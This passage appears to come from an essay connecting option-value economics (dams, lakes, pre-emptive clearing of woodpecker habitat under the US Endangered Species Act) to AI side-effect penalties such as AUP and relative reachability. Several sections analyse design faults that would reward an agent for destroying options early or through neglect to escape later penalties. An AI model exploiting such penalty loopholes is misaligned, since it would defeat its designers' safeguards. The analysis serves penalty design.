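Fisher and Hanemann's planner can postpone the dam and ignores only the prospect of learning, while other decision-makers ignore more. Graham-Tomasi's 1993 chapter contrasts this planner with one who maximises each period's payoff separately, from a model by the economist Ben Bernanke. *Information and the concept of option value* also treats Bernanke's measure as a different concept. A third kind of decision-maker looks ahead but considers only "now or never".

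The correct charge differs between them. The table gives it for the original valley and for a variant in which the wild valley may be worth 130 instead of 110.

| Decision-maker | Wild valley worth 110 or 0 | Wild valley worth 130 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only the present period | 25 | 35 |
| Can postpone but ignores learning | 25 | 30 |
| Thinks "now or never" and ignores learning | 30 | 30 |
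| Can postpone and plans for learning | 0 | 0 |

By Traeger's rule, the charge for a now-or-never decision-maker is quasi-option value plus simple option value, because this person overlooks both the chance to learn and the chance to build later. Quasi-option value alone is too small a charge. If the dam yielded 27 in the present period instead of 20, building now would beat never building by 27. Charging only the quasi-option value of 25 would not stop the decision-maker from building, although building is worth 87 and waiting is worth 90.

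The charge can also be too high. If a dam yields 35 now, building is worth 95 and waiting is worth 90, so an agency that already plans for learning should build. If a regulator adds the shadow tax of 25, the agency will wait, because the tax counts the benefit of learning a second time. A charge that is right for a short-sighted agent therefore becomes wrong if the agent learns to plan for later news, even though the valley has not changed.

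### An output of the analysis

Freeman (1984) argued in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development* that quasi-option value comes out of a full analysis of the decision. Fisher and Hanemann contrast it with *existence value*, what people would pay simply for a wild place to exist, which an analyst can estimate separately and add to the other benefits. The OECD's guide therefore accounts for learning by reformulating the decision rule.

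This limits what a charge can achieve, but it can still be useful because one party can work out the tax while another makes the decision. When only the builder knows the dam's present yield, the agency can still set the tax by analysing only the later period. It has to know what the valley might turn out to be worth, how likely each outcome is and when the actual value will become known. In 1993 Graham-Tomasi found that few people had tried to estimate the tax for real decisions.

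The designer of an AI agent is in a worse position than the agency. The shadow tax requires a list of everything that people might later care about, with probabilities, and designers use side-effect penalties because they can't write that list. A designer who had the list could give it to the agent and skip the charge.

### When the true goal arrives later

The AI model closest to Arrow and Fisher's is by Turner and colleagues. It gives the agent a list of possible goals with a probability for each. At each step, there is a fixed chance *p* that a human reveals the true goal. The agent's actions don't affect when this happens, just as news about the valley arrives whether or not the agency builds.

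Until the human speaks, the agent should maximise this reward in each state:

(1 − *p*) × average reward + *p* × average attainable value

The averages are over the possible goals, and the agent multiplies its usual discount factor by 1 − *p*, the chance that it is still waiting for the human. The average attainable value corresponds to *E* max in the economists' formula because the agent finds the best policy for each goal before averaging.

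Turner and colleagues also rewrite the formula so that it looks like a side-effect penalty:

average reward − *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (average attainable value after inaction since the start − average attainable value now)

Here the weight follows from the chance that the human speaks at each step, so the designer doesn't tune it. If that chance is 10 per cent, the weight is 1/9, and if it is 50 per cent, the weight is 1. The baseline doesn't affect which policy is best. It is what would have followed from inaction since the start, which the agent can't affect, so it subtracts the same amount from every plan. A stepwise baseline can change the best policy, because it depends on the agent's earlier actions.

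As an example, a gardening robot can pave over a lawn for good. Half the time its owner will turn out to want paving, worth *a* points a day, and half the time a lawn, worth 1 point a day. The discount factor is 0.9. If the owner never speaks, the robot should pave whenever *a* is above 1. Otherwise it should pave before hearing from the owner only if

*a* > 1 + 9*p*

With a 10 per cent daily chance of hearing, paving has to be worth 1.9 points a day, and with a 50 per cent chance it has to be worth 5.5. Costello and Kolstad find the same pattern in mining, where waiting becomes more attractive the sooner the facts will be known.

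When *p* is 0.1 and *a* is 1.5, paving raises the average daily reward from 0.5 to 0.75. But it lowers the average attainable value from 11.75 to 7.5, and one-ninth of that loss is 0.47. The robot subtracts this 0.47 from its reward on every day that the owner stays silent, so the penalty is larger than the gain of 0.25. Because the penalty continues after paving, the robot can't avoid it by paving early.

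Turner and colleagues used this model to test AUP in two gridworlds, one with a crate that the agent could push into a corner and one with a person it could bump into. The agents acted for ten steps and then learned the true goal. Each agent's score combined its discounted reward up to that point with the best it could still achieve. In the crate world, AUP outscored an unpenalized agent on 780 of 1,000 random true goals, and its average advantage over all 1,000 was 15.6 points. In the world with the person, AUP scored higher on only 493, with an average advantage of 1.2 points. The researchers could not explain why the results differed.

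AUP did far better when the true goal was to finish the task without the side effect, scoring 472 points more in the crate world and 495 more in the other. When Turner and colleagues reversed that goal, so that the agent should have caused the side effect, AUP scored only 2 points less in the crate world and 20 less in the other. These results are good evidence that AUP keeps useful options open in these two worlds, but they don't show that its penalty is the right size. Turner and colleagues say that they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution to their model. They describe choosing a baseline, and deciding whether to count gains, as still more of an art than a science.

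### A side-effect penalty in the valley

No published work seems to compare side-effect penalties with the shadow tax, so the comparison here rests on the formulas alone. Li comes closest, using Arrow and Fisher to argue for a higher threshold for taking irreversible digital actions, but that is a rule about when to act, not a charge on lost options.

A penalty on lost attainable value can equal the tax exactly, as it does in the valley example if the wild valley's two possible values are treated as two goals and only the next period counts. If the wild valley is worth 110, the agent can attain 110 by waiting and 60 by damming now, a loss of 50. If the wild valley is worth nothing, the agent can attain 60 either way. The average loss is 25, which is Graham-Tomasi's tax.

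This works because the goals are ones people might turn out to have, weighted by how likely they are. AUP's random goals aren't tied to what anyone will want. Suppose the wild valley had only a one in ten chance of being worth 110. The right tax would fall to 5 and the agency should build, but a penalty that weighted the two goals equally would still be 25 and would stop an agent that considers only the present period from building.

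AUP's absolute value adds another error, because it penalizes gains as well as losses. If one auxiliary goal were to sail on a lake, AUP would penalize the agent for making sailing possible, which nobody would regret. Relative reachability doesn't penalize gains, but it does penalize the loss of options that nobody would ever use. If a robot burns a cardboard box that its owner was about to throw away, the correct penalty is zero, but relative reachability still penalizes the robot because it can never again reach any state in which the box exists.

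The tax also measures losses to whoever benefits from the valley. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the future-task bonus protect the agent's own options instead. The paper makes avoiding harm to the recipient of care a constraint that takes priority over the agent's task, so no amount of task reward can offset that harm.

### When holding an option costs something

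An agent gains nothing by destroying an option that takes no effort or resources to keep, as long as nobody else behaves differently because the agent has it. The agent can ignore the option, so having it can't make the agent worse off.

This changes if the designer charges the agent for holding the option. A charge of *h* in every period from now on has a discounted total of *h* ÷ (1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. If destroying the option is free, an agent that would otherwise hold it indefinitely gains by doing so when

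*h* ÷ (1 − *γ*) > value of the option

With a discount factor of 0.9, a charge of 0.3 per period that never ends totals 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, so the agent drops an option worth 2. Any permanent charge above 0.2 per period has the same effect. If the 0.3 charge lasts ten periods or fewer, its discounted total stays below 2 and the agent keeps the option.

A designer could add a charge for destroying the option. If that charge were 1.5, the agent would lose 3.5 in total by destroying the option and save only 3, so it would keep the option. But the designer would be using one charge to cancel the effect of another, and would have to set both correctly.

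A penalty on changes in attainable value can charge an agent for holding an option, which few designers would intend. The parcel robot, for example, incurred a charge on every trip for as long as its arm worked.

### When closing early is cheaper

An agent may also close an option now because it expects a larger charge later. Suppose that the option has no other use to the agent, and that closing it now avoids the later charge altogether. Closing early then pays when

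cost of closing + today's charge < *γ* × chance of the later charge × size of the later charge

For example, suppose closing the option lowers the agent's reward by 0.1, today's charge is 0.2, and there is an even chance of a charge of 1 next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses 0.3 by closing now and avoids an expected 0.45. Closing early stops being worthwhile if today's charge rises above 0.35, or if the chance of the later charge falls below one in three. If the option is worth something to the agent, that value belongs on the left-hand side. An option worth 0.2 would lower the break-even charge from 0.35 to 0.15.

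A landowner who expects a habitat rule next year faces this calculation, as does a mine owner who may lose the chance of a permit once the damage is known. Costello and Kolstad observe that such a mine owner may gain by lobbying for approval before the damage is known. In the valley, a company that receives all the dam's income would get 80 if the agency approved the dam today. If the agency waits, the company has an even chance of getting 60 or nothing, an average of 30. Early approval is therefore worth 50 more to the company than waiting, although waiting is worth 10 more to everyone combined.

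A charge that applies from the beginning and never rises gives an agent no reason to hurry, because the agent would pay at least as much today as it could expect to pay later. The shadow tax meets this requirement. An agent pays it for closing an option before the news arrives, but pays nothing for keeping the option open or for closing it afterwards. The timing of a charge matters as much as the amount, because if the agency announces today that a tax of 25 will begin next year, the builder has a reason to start this year.

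### Design faults that reward closing options

Several features of side-effect penalties create a holding charge or make early closure cheap.

| Design fault | Where it occurs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Charging for the options an agent has | Penalties on empowerment | Creates a holding charge |
| Charging for every rise and fall in attainable value | AUP | Acts as a holding charge while the agent works |
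| Counting a loss only once | Stepwise inaction baseline | Keeps today's charge small |
| Treating doing nothing as free | Baselines of inaction | Makes closure by neglect free |
| Limiting the charge for an irreversible act | Distance measures that are the same in both directions | Keeps today's charge small |
| Starting with a low weight that may rise | Calibrated Collective Oversight | Makes later charges larger than today's |

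None of these faults is enough by itself to cause harm. Counting a loss once and limiting the charge are both harmless if the agent has no later charges to escape.

The charge is limited when a planner scores routes by their estimated distance from the goal, using a distance measure that is the same in both directions. Falling into a pit takes one step, so such a measure implies that climbing out takes one step too. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that an irreversible outcome then adds at most three times the planning horizon to a route's score, however long the episode is. The planner may therefore risk the pit to avoid a longer but safe route. If the measure reflects that there is no way back, the same outcome adds the length of the whole episode to the score.

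The low starting weight is a risk only if the agent looks ahead. If the overseers' scores in Overman and Bayati's method were attainable values, an agent that expected the weight to rise would benefit from giving up its options while the weight was still low, provided that nobody counted giving them up as harm in itself. Their experiments did not test for this.

Relative reachability without discounting, an existing penalty, avoids most of these faults. As Krakovna and colleagues note, it charges only for irreversible changes, so a robot isn't charged for trips to and from the kitchen and has no such charge to escape. If nothing happens by chance and the robot can't lose options through neglect, it gains nothing by closing them early. The penalty still differs from the shadow tax because it would charge the robot as much for burning the unwanted cardboard box as for burning one that its owner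 meant to keep.

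## When is keeping options open the wrong advice?

In the valley example, the information arrives whether or not anyone builds a dam. Economists call this *independent learning*. Under *dependent learning*, an agency can get the information only by acting, so it learns nothing by waiting.

Freeman (1984) raised this objection, as did Miller and Lad's *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (1984). Freeman considered an extreme case where leaving the land untouched yields no information and any development, however small, yields all the information. In that case, the agency should develop at least a small part of the land.

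Suppose the agency can flood any share of the valley, and the benefits are the same as before, scaled to the share flooded. If only building reveals what the wild valley is worth, leaving the whole valley alone is worth 65, flooding all of it is worth 80, and flooding one hundredth before deciding about the rest is worth 89.9.

A shadow tax of 25 was correct when the news arrived whether or not anyone built, but here it does harm. A builder who ignores learning gains 15 by damming the whole valley now instead of later, so the larger tax stops the dam. The agency then learns nothing and ends up with 65, which is 15 less than it would get with no tax. The agency would do better to exempt the first hundredth of the valley and tax the rest, because the builder would then build only the small dam.

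Most of the valley therefore still deserves protection. With the small dam in place, learning adds 24.75 to the value of leaving the rest alone for now, almost the same as before. This is what Fisher and Hanemann mean when, in the published version of their reply to Freeman, they call the positive sign of quasi-option value "surprisingly robust" to the type of learning.

### How much must one build to find out?

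Fisher and Hanemann reply to Freeman that the facts to establish are whether development is the only way to get the information and how much development is needed. They accept that an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But they think this example is unusual, because in most disputes over wild land the main uncertainty is about what development would destroy. Research can settle that without any building, as with the wild plants discussed earlier. A proposal to develop the land may prompt the research, but the research doesn't depend on the development going ahead.

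Research also costs money. The information is worth 10 in the original valley, so a study that costs more than that isn't worth commissioning.

Their reply is convincing for unstudied plants. It is weaker where the question is how an ecosystem responds to disturbance. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, give the example of a forest where felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out, and felling more reveals more. They replace Freeman's all-or-nothing assumption with a chance of learning that rises with the share of land developed:

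chance of learning = *q* + *λ* × share developed

Here *q* is the chance that research settles the question by itself, and *λ* is the extra chance of settling it by developing everything. The *testing value* is what an agency gains from being able to learn from development as well as research.

The table applies their model to the valley, assuming that flooding all of it would make learning certain.

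| Chance that research succeeds | Best share to keep wild, research only | Value | Best share to keep wild, research and building | Value | Testing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 80 | 20% | 81 | 1 |
| 50% | None | 80 | 40% | 82 | 2 |
| 70% | All | 82.5 | 67% | 83.3 | 0.8 |
| 80% | All | 85 | All | 85 | 0 |

In the second row, a 50 per cent chance of learning from research is too low to justify waiting, so an agency that can learn only from research floods the whole valley. If it can also learn from building, it floods 60 per cent, which raises its chance of learning to 80 per cent, and preserves the rest until it knows more. In the third row, being able to learn from building leads the agency to flood a third of a valley it would otherwise have left alone. Dependent learning can therefore justify more preservation or less, depending on what the agency would have done without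 it.

Attanasi and Montesano (2011) argue in *The Value of Endogenous above Exogenous Information in Irreversible Environmental Decisions* that testing value increases with the chance of successful research in cases where testing saves land, which is consistent with the table. An earlier version of the paper made this claim for all cases where testing value is positive, but the table contradicts that, since testing value falls from 2 to 0.8 between the second and third rows. They suggest shale gas as an application, because drilling shows both how much gas there is and how much damage extraction does.

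Protection can produce information too. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) point out that if the main uncertainty is about what pollution control would achieve, controlling pollution is the way to find out. For example, a town that treats its sewage will see whether the fish come back. In such cases, dependent learning strengthens the case for protection.

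### When caution is irreversible too

Protecting the environment often means buying equipment that has no other use, and the money is lost if the threat turns out to be small. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the resulting conflict for pollutants that build up over time. The prospect of learning more about the threat is a reason to emit less today, in case the damage is permanent, but also to spend less on pollution control, in case the money is wasted.

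In a hypothetical example, a town discharges sewage into a lake and can build a treatment plant for 40, either now or next period. Next period, the town will learn whether a healthy lake is worth 100 or nothing, which are equally likely. Building now saves the lake for certain and is worth 50 − 40 = 10 on average. If the town waits, it can build only if the lake proves valuable. Waiting is worth 30 on average if the lake is certain to survive the delay, and 30*k* if its chance of surviving is *k*.

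If the town can sell the plant for *r* when the lake proves worthless, the value of building now rises to 10 + *r* ÷ 2.

| If the town waits, the lake | Plant can't be resold | Plant resells for 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly survives | Wait (30 against 10) | No difference (30 each) |
| Has an even chance | Wait (15 against 10) | Build now (30 against 15) |
| Certainly dies | Build now (10 against 0) | Build now (30 against 0) |

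A town that expected to learn nothing would never do better by waiting, because building next period without new information is worth at most 10. In the first two rows of the middle column, the town waits only because it may learn something, so here better information leads to less protection today. A penalty on lost options that counted only the lake would push the town to build too early, because spending 40 on the plant also gives up an option.

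Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, reaches a similar conclusion about policies that may turn out to be irreversible. The chance that a government will be unable to cut its investment later is a reason to invest less now, while the chance that it will be unable to increase it is a reason to invest more. If both are possible, the combined effect can favor investing either more or less. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, say that policy in such cases depends on two thresholds, one environmental and one economic.

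In the bottom row of the table, doing nothing closes the option. Fisher and Hanemann call this a sin of omission, and they had real lakes in mind. When farms and sewers feed nutrients into a lake, algae multiply and the trout decline. Cutting off the supply may not bring the trout back, because the algae recycle the nutrients already in the lake and another fish may have taken the trout's place.

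A period is *critical* if a manager who fails to act in it will never find it worthwhile to act later, whatever the news. In a critical period, the prospect of learning always strengthens the case for acting, because information is useless to a manager who has let the period pass. A period can be critical even if reversing course later is physically possible, as long as it would never be worthwhile. For example, someone could convert a lakeside steel mill into a bowling alley, but that possibility matters only if there might one day be a good reason to do it.

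The advice is less clear if the damage becomes permanent only after a delay. A manager who does nothing this year can still respond to next year's news, so information has some value whether or not the manager acts now. Fisher and Hanemann expected that information would usually be worth more to a manager who acts early, but they could not prove this and left the question to case studies.

### When does better information call for more caution?

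In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a general way to tell which direction learning pushes a first decision. His method uses the best result that a decision-maker can expect after the first decision, given what they believe when they make the second:

*J*(*a*, *ρ*) = max over *b* of the expected value of *U*(*a*, *b*, *x*)

Here *a* is the first decision, such as how much land to develop, and *b* is the second. *x* is the unknown fact, *U* is the payoff, and *ρ* gives the probability the decision-maker assigns to each possible value of *x*.

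The version in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018) compares two first decisions by subtracting *J* for the smaller one from *J* for the larger one. Better information spreads beliefs out, moving probabilities closer to 0 or 1. If the difference is *concave* in beliefs, spreading them out never raises its average, and better information leads to a smaller first decision. If the difference is *convex*, spreading beliefs out never lowers its average, and better information leads to a larger first decision.

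In the valley, a dam built now will yield 60 in the next period whether or not the valley is valuable. If the valley is left wild, the agency can get the larger of 60 and 110 times the probability that the valley is valuable. At even odds, both choices give 60, so the difference is zero. If the agency learns whether the valley is valuable, the difference is 60 − 110 = −50 if it is and zero if it is worthless, an average of −25. Learning therefore makes damming now 25 worse relative to waiting, which is the quasi-option value.

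Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, proves that learning always favours caution if the payoffs of the two periods are separate and add up, each further unit of development brings a smaller gain than the last, and development today affects the next period only by ruling out choices. De Lara notes that if development didn't rule out later choices, learning wouldn't change the first decision.

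The result can fail if people can undo development at a cost. In the hypothetical forest from the previous section, the first hectare cleared will bring either 70 or 10 next period, and each further hectare brings 1 less. Suppose the first hectare brings 60 this period and the agency can restore cleared land for 5 a hectare. If it expects to learn nothing about next period's return, it clears 55 hectares and plans to restore 10 of them. If it expects to learn which return it will get, it clears 57.5, because there is an even chance that it will want to keep all the cleared land and so pay nothing for restoration.

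Mäler also finds that learning can either increase or reduce initial clearing when restoration has a fixed cost per unit, but says that it increases small clearings and reduces large ones. The opposite happens in the forest example. If the first hectare brings only 20 this period, expecting to learn reduces the area the agency clears from 20 hectares to 17.5.

Climate change violates the assumption that today's decision matters later only through the choices it rules out, because past emissions also do damage directly. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) show that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions, so his analysis can't determine whether the prospect of learning more calls for larger cuts today. In a working-paper version, they also adapt an empirical model and find that for most parameter values,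 countries should cut emissions *less* now if they expect better information about the damage.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) explain how the prospect of better information can have opposing effects on consumption now, even when nothing is irreversible. In their model, people consume a good that may prove toxic, and the damage depends on how much they consume over two periods. Better information lets people adjust later, so they expect to be better off and worry less about consuming now. But it also makes their later exposure depend on the news, which makes the future riskier and leads people who save against risk to consume less now.

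For small risks, or risks with only two possible outcomes, the second effect outweighs the first only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. Prudence measures how strongly people save when the future becomes riskier. In the most common models, where relative risk aversion is constant, the condition holds only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1 or less. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of this coefficient from 0.1 to 100, and it would have to be about 30 to explain the high historical returns on shares. If it is that high, better information should lead people to consume more of the suspect good today.

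In their simulations, the effect of learning depends heavily on this parameter. At first, two levels of damage are equally likely, and the most informative research shifts the odds to 70–30 one way or the other. With the parameter at 0.5, the prospect of this research cuts present consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if nobody can remove the toxin faster than it decays. With the parameter at 1, learning has no effect unless the toxin is irreversible in this sense. With the parameter at 2, learning raises consumption when the damage is reversible. When the damage is irreversible, the two effects work in opposite directions, and making the research more informative can lower consumption at one point and raise it at another.

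Many climate models of the 1990s set the parameter at 1. Gollier and colleagues suggest this may be why those models found that learning made little difference to policy. Others had used that result to argue for modest emission cuts.

### Refraining and exploring

Any penalty on lost options depends on assumptions about which choice preserves them and how the agent learns new information. Turner and colleagues' model of an AI agent, for example, assumes that what the agent learns doesn't depend on what it does. Suppose instead that a household robot finds a sealed parcel that may contain medicine that needs refrigeration. The only way to find out is to break the seal, which is irreversible, but any medicine inside will spoil if the robot leaves the parcel alone. A penalty measured against inaction counts the broken seal but not the spoiled medicine. If one of the auxiliary goals needs the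 medicine, AUP also penalizes the robot for saving it, because AUP penalizes gains as well as losses.

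## Do landowners destroy options to escape a charge on them?

In theory, an agent gains by closing an option early when the charge it expects later is larger than the loss from closing the option now. The best evidence that people do this comes from landowners' responses to the US Endangered Species Act of 1973, especially in pine forests where the arrival of a rare woodpecker could stop the owner from selling timber.

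The Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal, and it defines taking to include harm. In 1975 the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which enforces most of the Act, decided that damaging habitat could count as harm. From 1981 the definition of harm covered significant changes to habitat that actually killed or injured wildlife by disrupting breeding, feeding or sheltering. The Supreme Court upheld this definition in 1995, and it lasted until September 2026. The Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) gives its history.

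The restriction applied only where the animal was present. An owner could not legally clear a stand of old pines where woodpeckers nested, but a neighbour with identical pines and no woodpeckers could cut down every tree. The neighbour therefore had a reason for *pre-emptive destruction*, destroying an option before a rule or charge that depends on its existence can apply. The option here is the land's future use as old forest, which takes decades to regrow.

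*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) quotes a 1996 guide in which the National Association of Home Builders told developers that the surest protection against restrictions under the Act was to keep their land in a condition that protected species could not occupy. The association called this the "scorched earth" technique.

### A bird that needs old trees

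The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in small family groups called colonies in the pine forests of the American South. It usually digs its nest holes in pines more than 70 years old, sometimes in pines of 40 to 70 years, and it can feed among trees as young as 30. It may fly up to 15 miles to find a new home. Old pines a few miles from woodpeckers may therefore attract a colony, but an owner who cuts pines young can be fairly sure of never housing one.

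Guidelines issued in 1985 required private owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Lueck and Michael report estimates that keeping 200 acres of mature pine for a single colony would cost the owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber sales, at mid-1990s prices.

The best-known case is Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner. To protect twelve colonies, the Fish and Wildlife Service barred him from harvesting timber on 1,500 of his 7,200 acres, where a consultant valued the trees at $2 million. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004) describes how Cone then clear-cut possible habitat on the rest of the property. He also began cutting trees at 40 years old instead of 80.

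### When clearing pays

Lueck and Michael's 2003 model has two periods. In the first, the owner of an empty stand either cuts it early or leaves it. If the owner leaves it, woodpeckers may move in, and if they do, the Fish and Wildlife Service may find them. The owner then loses the timber income and can earn only a little from uses that suit the birds, such as quail hunting. If no birds come, or nobody finds them, the owner cuts the stand in the second period, when the timber is worth most. An owner who wants the highest expected income cuts early if

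chance that birds arrive × chance that the agency finds them × income lost to the rule > cost of cutting early

Suppose a colony would cost the owner $100,000, the chance of one arriving is 10 per cent and the agency is sure to find it. The expected loss is $10,000, so the owner clears the stand if cutting early costs less than that. This is the earlier condition for early closure with today's charge set to zero, because clearing an empty stand is legal. The agency can't stop the owner from clearing it because it has no power over the land until the birds arrive.

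Landowners may lose very little money by cutting early. Lueck and Michael put the best commercial age for felling southern pine at 30 to 35 years. Most owners of older stands have kept them partly for hunting or scenery. If they clear the stands, they give up those pleasures but may make more money from timber.

The model leaves out two other ways to escape the rule. Owners can kill the birds secretly, which rural Americans call "shoot, shovel, and shut up". They can also neglect the land and let hardwoods grow up among the pines, so that the stand gradually stops being good habitat without the owner doing anything that looks like destruction. A robot could similarly let its arm seize up by not oiling it.

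### The North Carolina plots

To test the model, Lueck and Michael used a US Forest Service survey of randomly chosen forest plots in North Carolina. Surveyors visited the plots in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. The strict 1985 guidelines were in force for most of the time between visits. Lueck and Michael kept the 1,199 privately owned plots of pine or mixed pine and oak within the woodpecker's historical range. Owners had harvested 385 of these, or 32 per cent, by the second visit.

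The researchers could not observe how much each owner feared woodpeckers, so they counted the known colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. The average plot had 28 colonies within 15 miles, with a range of 0 to 526. They used a *probit* model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how the number of colonies changed the chance of harvest. The model also accounted for the trees' age, species and value, how fast pines grew on the site, and whether a timber company owned it.

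The table gives the estimated chance that an owner harvested a stand during the survey period. Seven colonies is the average for the coastal counties with the fewest woodpeckers, and 171 is the average for the five counties of the Sandhills, the region with the most.

| Age of stand | No colonies within 15 miles | 7 colonies | 171 colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 28.0% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 44.3% | 50.9% |
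| 70 years | 61.5% | 61.7% | 67.8% |

A large number of colonies raised the chance of harvest by six to seven percentage points, a relative increase of about 15 per cent for a 50-year-old stand, while a few colonies made almost no difference.

The second test looked at how old the trees were when owners cut them. Most of the stands had not been cut by 1990, so their age at harvest was known only to be higher than their age that year. Lueck and Michael used a *censored regression*, which allows for incomplete records of this kind. Each extra colony within 15 miles brought harvest forward by about a week, so going from seven colonies to 171 brought it forward by 3.3 years. They think it more likely that a few owners behaved like Cone than that every owner cut slightly early. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average harvest age would fall by three years.

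Lueck and Michael calculated from these estimates that owners in the Sandhills cleared between 4,100 and 13,300 acres to avoid the rule, or roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the private pine forest there that was old enough for woodpeckers. Under ideal conditions, that land could have housed 21 to 67 colonies. Only 84 colonies lived on private land in the Sandhills in the early 1980s, so even the lower figure is substantial. But the Act also stopped owners from cutting stands that already had birds, and Lueck and Michael had no way to estimate how much forest this saved, so their study can't show whether the Act left the woodpecker with more habitat or less.

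### Could something else explain it?

The statistical evidence is weaker than it may look from the table. The effect was significant for colonies within 10 and 15 miles but not within 5, where owners would presumably worry most. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of the closest plots already had woodpeckers, so their owners couldn't legally cut. That is plausible, but they had no data to check it. They also used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. Some of their 15-mile estimates would not be significant at the usual threshold in a two-tailed test.

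Because so many of the colonies were in the Sandhills, the comparison is partly between the Sandhills and everywhere else. If something else made Sandhills owners cut early, it would look as if they were cutting to keep woodpeckers away. For example, they may have been closer to sawmills, which would make their timber cheaper to deliver. Lueck and Michael had no data on distance to sawmills.

Later work makes a coincidence less likely. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners close to known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and more likely to clear-cut it, which removes every tree that a woodpecker could use. Byl (2015), in *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation*, estimated that North Carolina owners were 25 per cent more likely to harvest mature pines if woodpeckers lived nearby. In *Perverse Incentives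 and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act*, Byl (2019) linked membership of a Safe Harbor programme, which protects owners from further restrictions, to a fall of 7 to 13 percentage points in harvesting. Joining should have made little difference if owners had been cutting early only because of sawmills. However, owners chose whether to join, and those who did may already have been less keen to cut, although Byl tried to allow for this by comparing them with similar owners.

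Lueck and Michael's 2004 follow-up points the same way, but its main estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It adds a survey of 530 North Carolina forest owners and their harvests between 1993 and 1997, in which going from few colonies to many brought harvest forward by only about 0.7 years. One possible reason for the weak result is that the survey had less information about the trees and their value. The other is that landowners had less reason to fear the rule. In 1992 the Fish and Wildlife Service drafted guidance that halved the old pine required for each colony, and in 1995 it started the first Safe Harbor programme in the Sandhills.

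Some of the surveyed owners raked up fallen pine needles and sold them as garden mulch. Woodpeckers don't interfere with this business, and the open forest the birds like is ideal for it. These owners did not cut early when colonies were nearby, and they may even have let their trees grow longer. The model predicts this, because an owner who can still earn money from an occupied stand loses less when the birds arrive.

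Managers of public land don't keep the money from timber sales, so they have little reason to rush to log before restrictions arrive. Lueck and Michael studied the Pacific Northwest, where environmental groups used the northern spotted owl to challenge logging in old forests. After 1988, harvests fell sharply on public land and hardly changed on land owned by timber companies. This fits their argument but doesn't test it well, because courts and agencies had put nearly 11 million acres of federal land off limits by 1996. Harvests on private land had risen between 1982 and 1988, and Lueck and Michael suggest that companies may have been cutting old trees before the restrictions came.

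### Owls, mice and houses

Owners who want to build houses have a similar reason to hurry. In *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) studied the edge of Tucson, Arizona, where the government had mapped critical habitat for the cactus ferruginous pygmy owl. Across more than 60,000 plots, they found that owners developed land inside the mapped area about a year earlier than similar land outside it. Development sped up after events likely to alarm owners, and undeveloped plots inside the area lost value when the map came out. List and colleagues called these results "quite preliminary".

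The model by List and colleagues extends the problem of when to build a factory. A yearly risk of losing the right to build has the same effect as a higher interest rate during the wait, so it lowers the value at which the owner builds. In the earlier factory example, a 4 per cent yearly risk would lower that value from 200 to about 164. This result depends on the owner not knowing when the right might be lost. They note that if everyone knew the date, no owner would act before the last day.

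They also cite a 2003 survey by Brook and colleagues in which about one landowner in four admitted managing land to discourage colonies of a protected mouse. Lueck and Michael cite a 1999 newspaper report that, after North Carolina regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, owners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months.

Other studies of housing show no general rush to build. *The Effects of Critical Habitat Designation on Housing Supply*, which covers 13 years of permits in California, found that when the government proposed critical habitat of median size, housing permits fell by 23.5 per cent in the short run and 37 per cent in the long run. Owners typically built less once the proposal was public, though some may have built before it.

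Research since 2020 has focused on what the Act costs landowners and house builders. *The Cost of Species Protection* (Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues, 2025) compared plots across the United States with identical histories of protection and found no evidence that the Act affected construction permits. Marginal Revolution's *The Endangered Species Act Reduces Housing* (2026) summarises a study by Max Tabarrok, which found that each additional listing of a species reduced permits by about 10 per cent in places where the species lived.

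These two studies reach different conclusions about building, but neither shows whether owners destroy habitat early. Owners can clear empty land before a species arrives without getting a building permit, and the loss of a few thousand acres of pine could easily go unnoticed in a national average. Byl's 2019 paper appears to be the most recent direct estimate of early habitat destruction.

### How common is it?

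The evidence for pre-emptive destruction goes beyond stories, because the North Carolina studies used random plots and harvest records. Some scholars have dismissed the practice as a handful of celebrated cases, and the supporting stories often come from the Act's opponents. The Cato Institute's *Anti-Conservation Incentives*, for example, describes Texans razing the junipers that golden-cheeked warblers prefer. But environmentalists have reported the same behaviour.

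Those studies also support part of the sceptics' case. Even in the Sandhills in the 1980s, with more than a hundred colonies nearby and the strictest version of the rule, the estimated effect was about seven extra harvests for every hundred stands. So most owners did what they would have done without the birds. Lueck and Michael expect less pre-emption for species whose habitat is scattered, poorly understood or hard to destroy. A pine stand is unusually easy to make unsuitable for the birds, and the owner gets paid for the harvest that does it.

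### The rule changes in 2026

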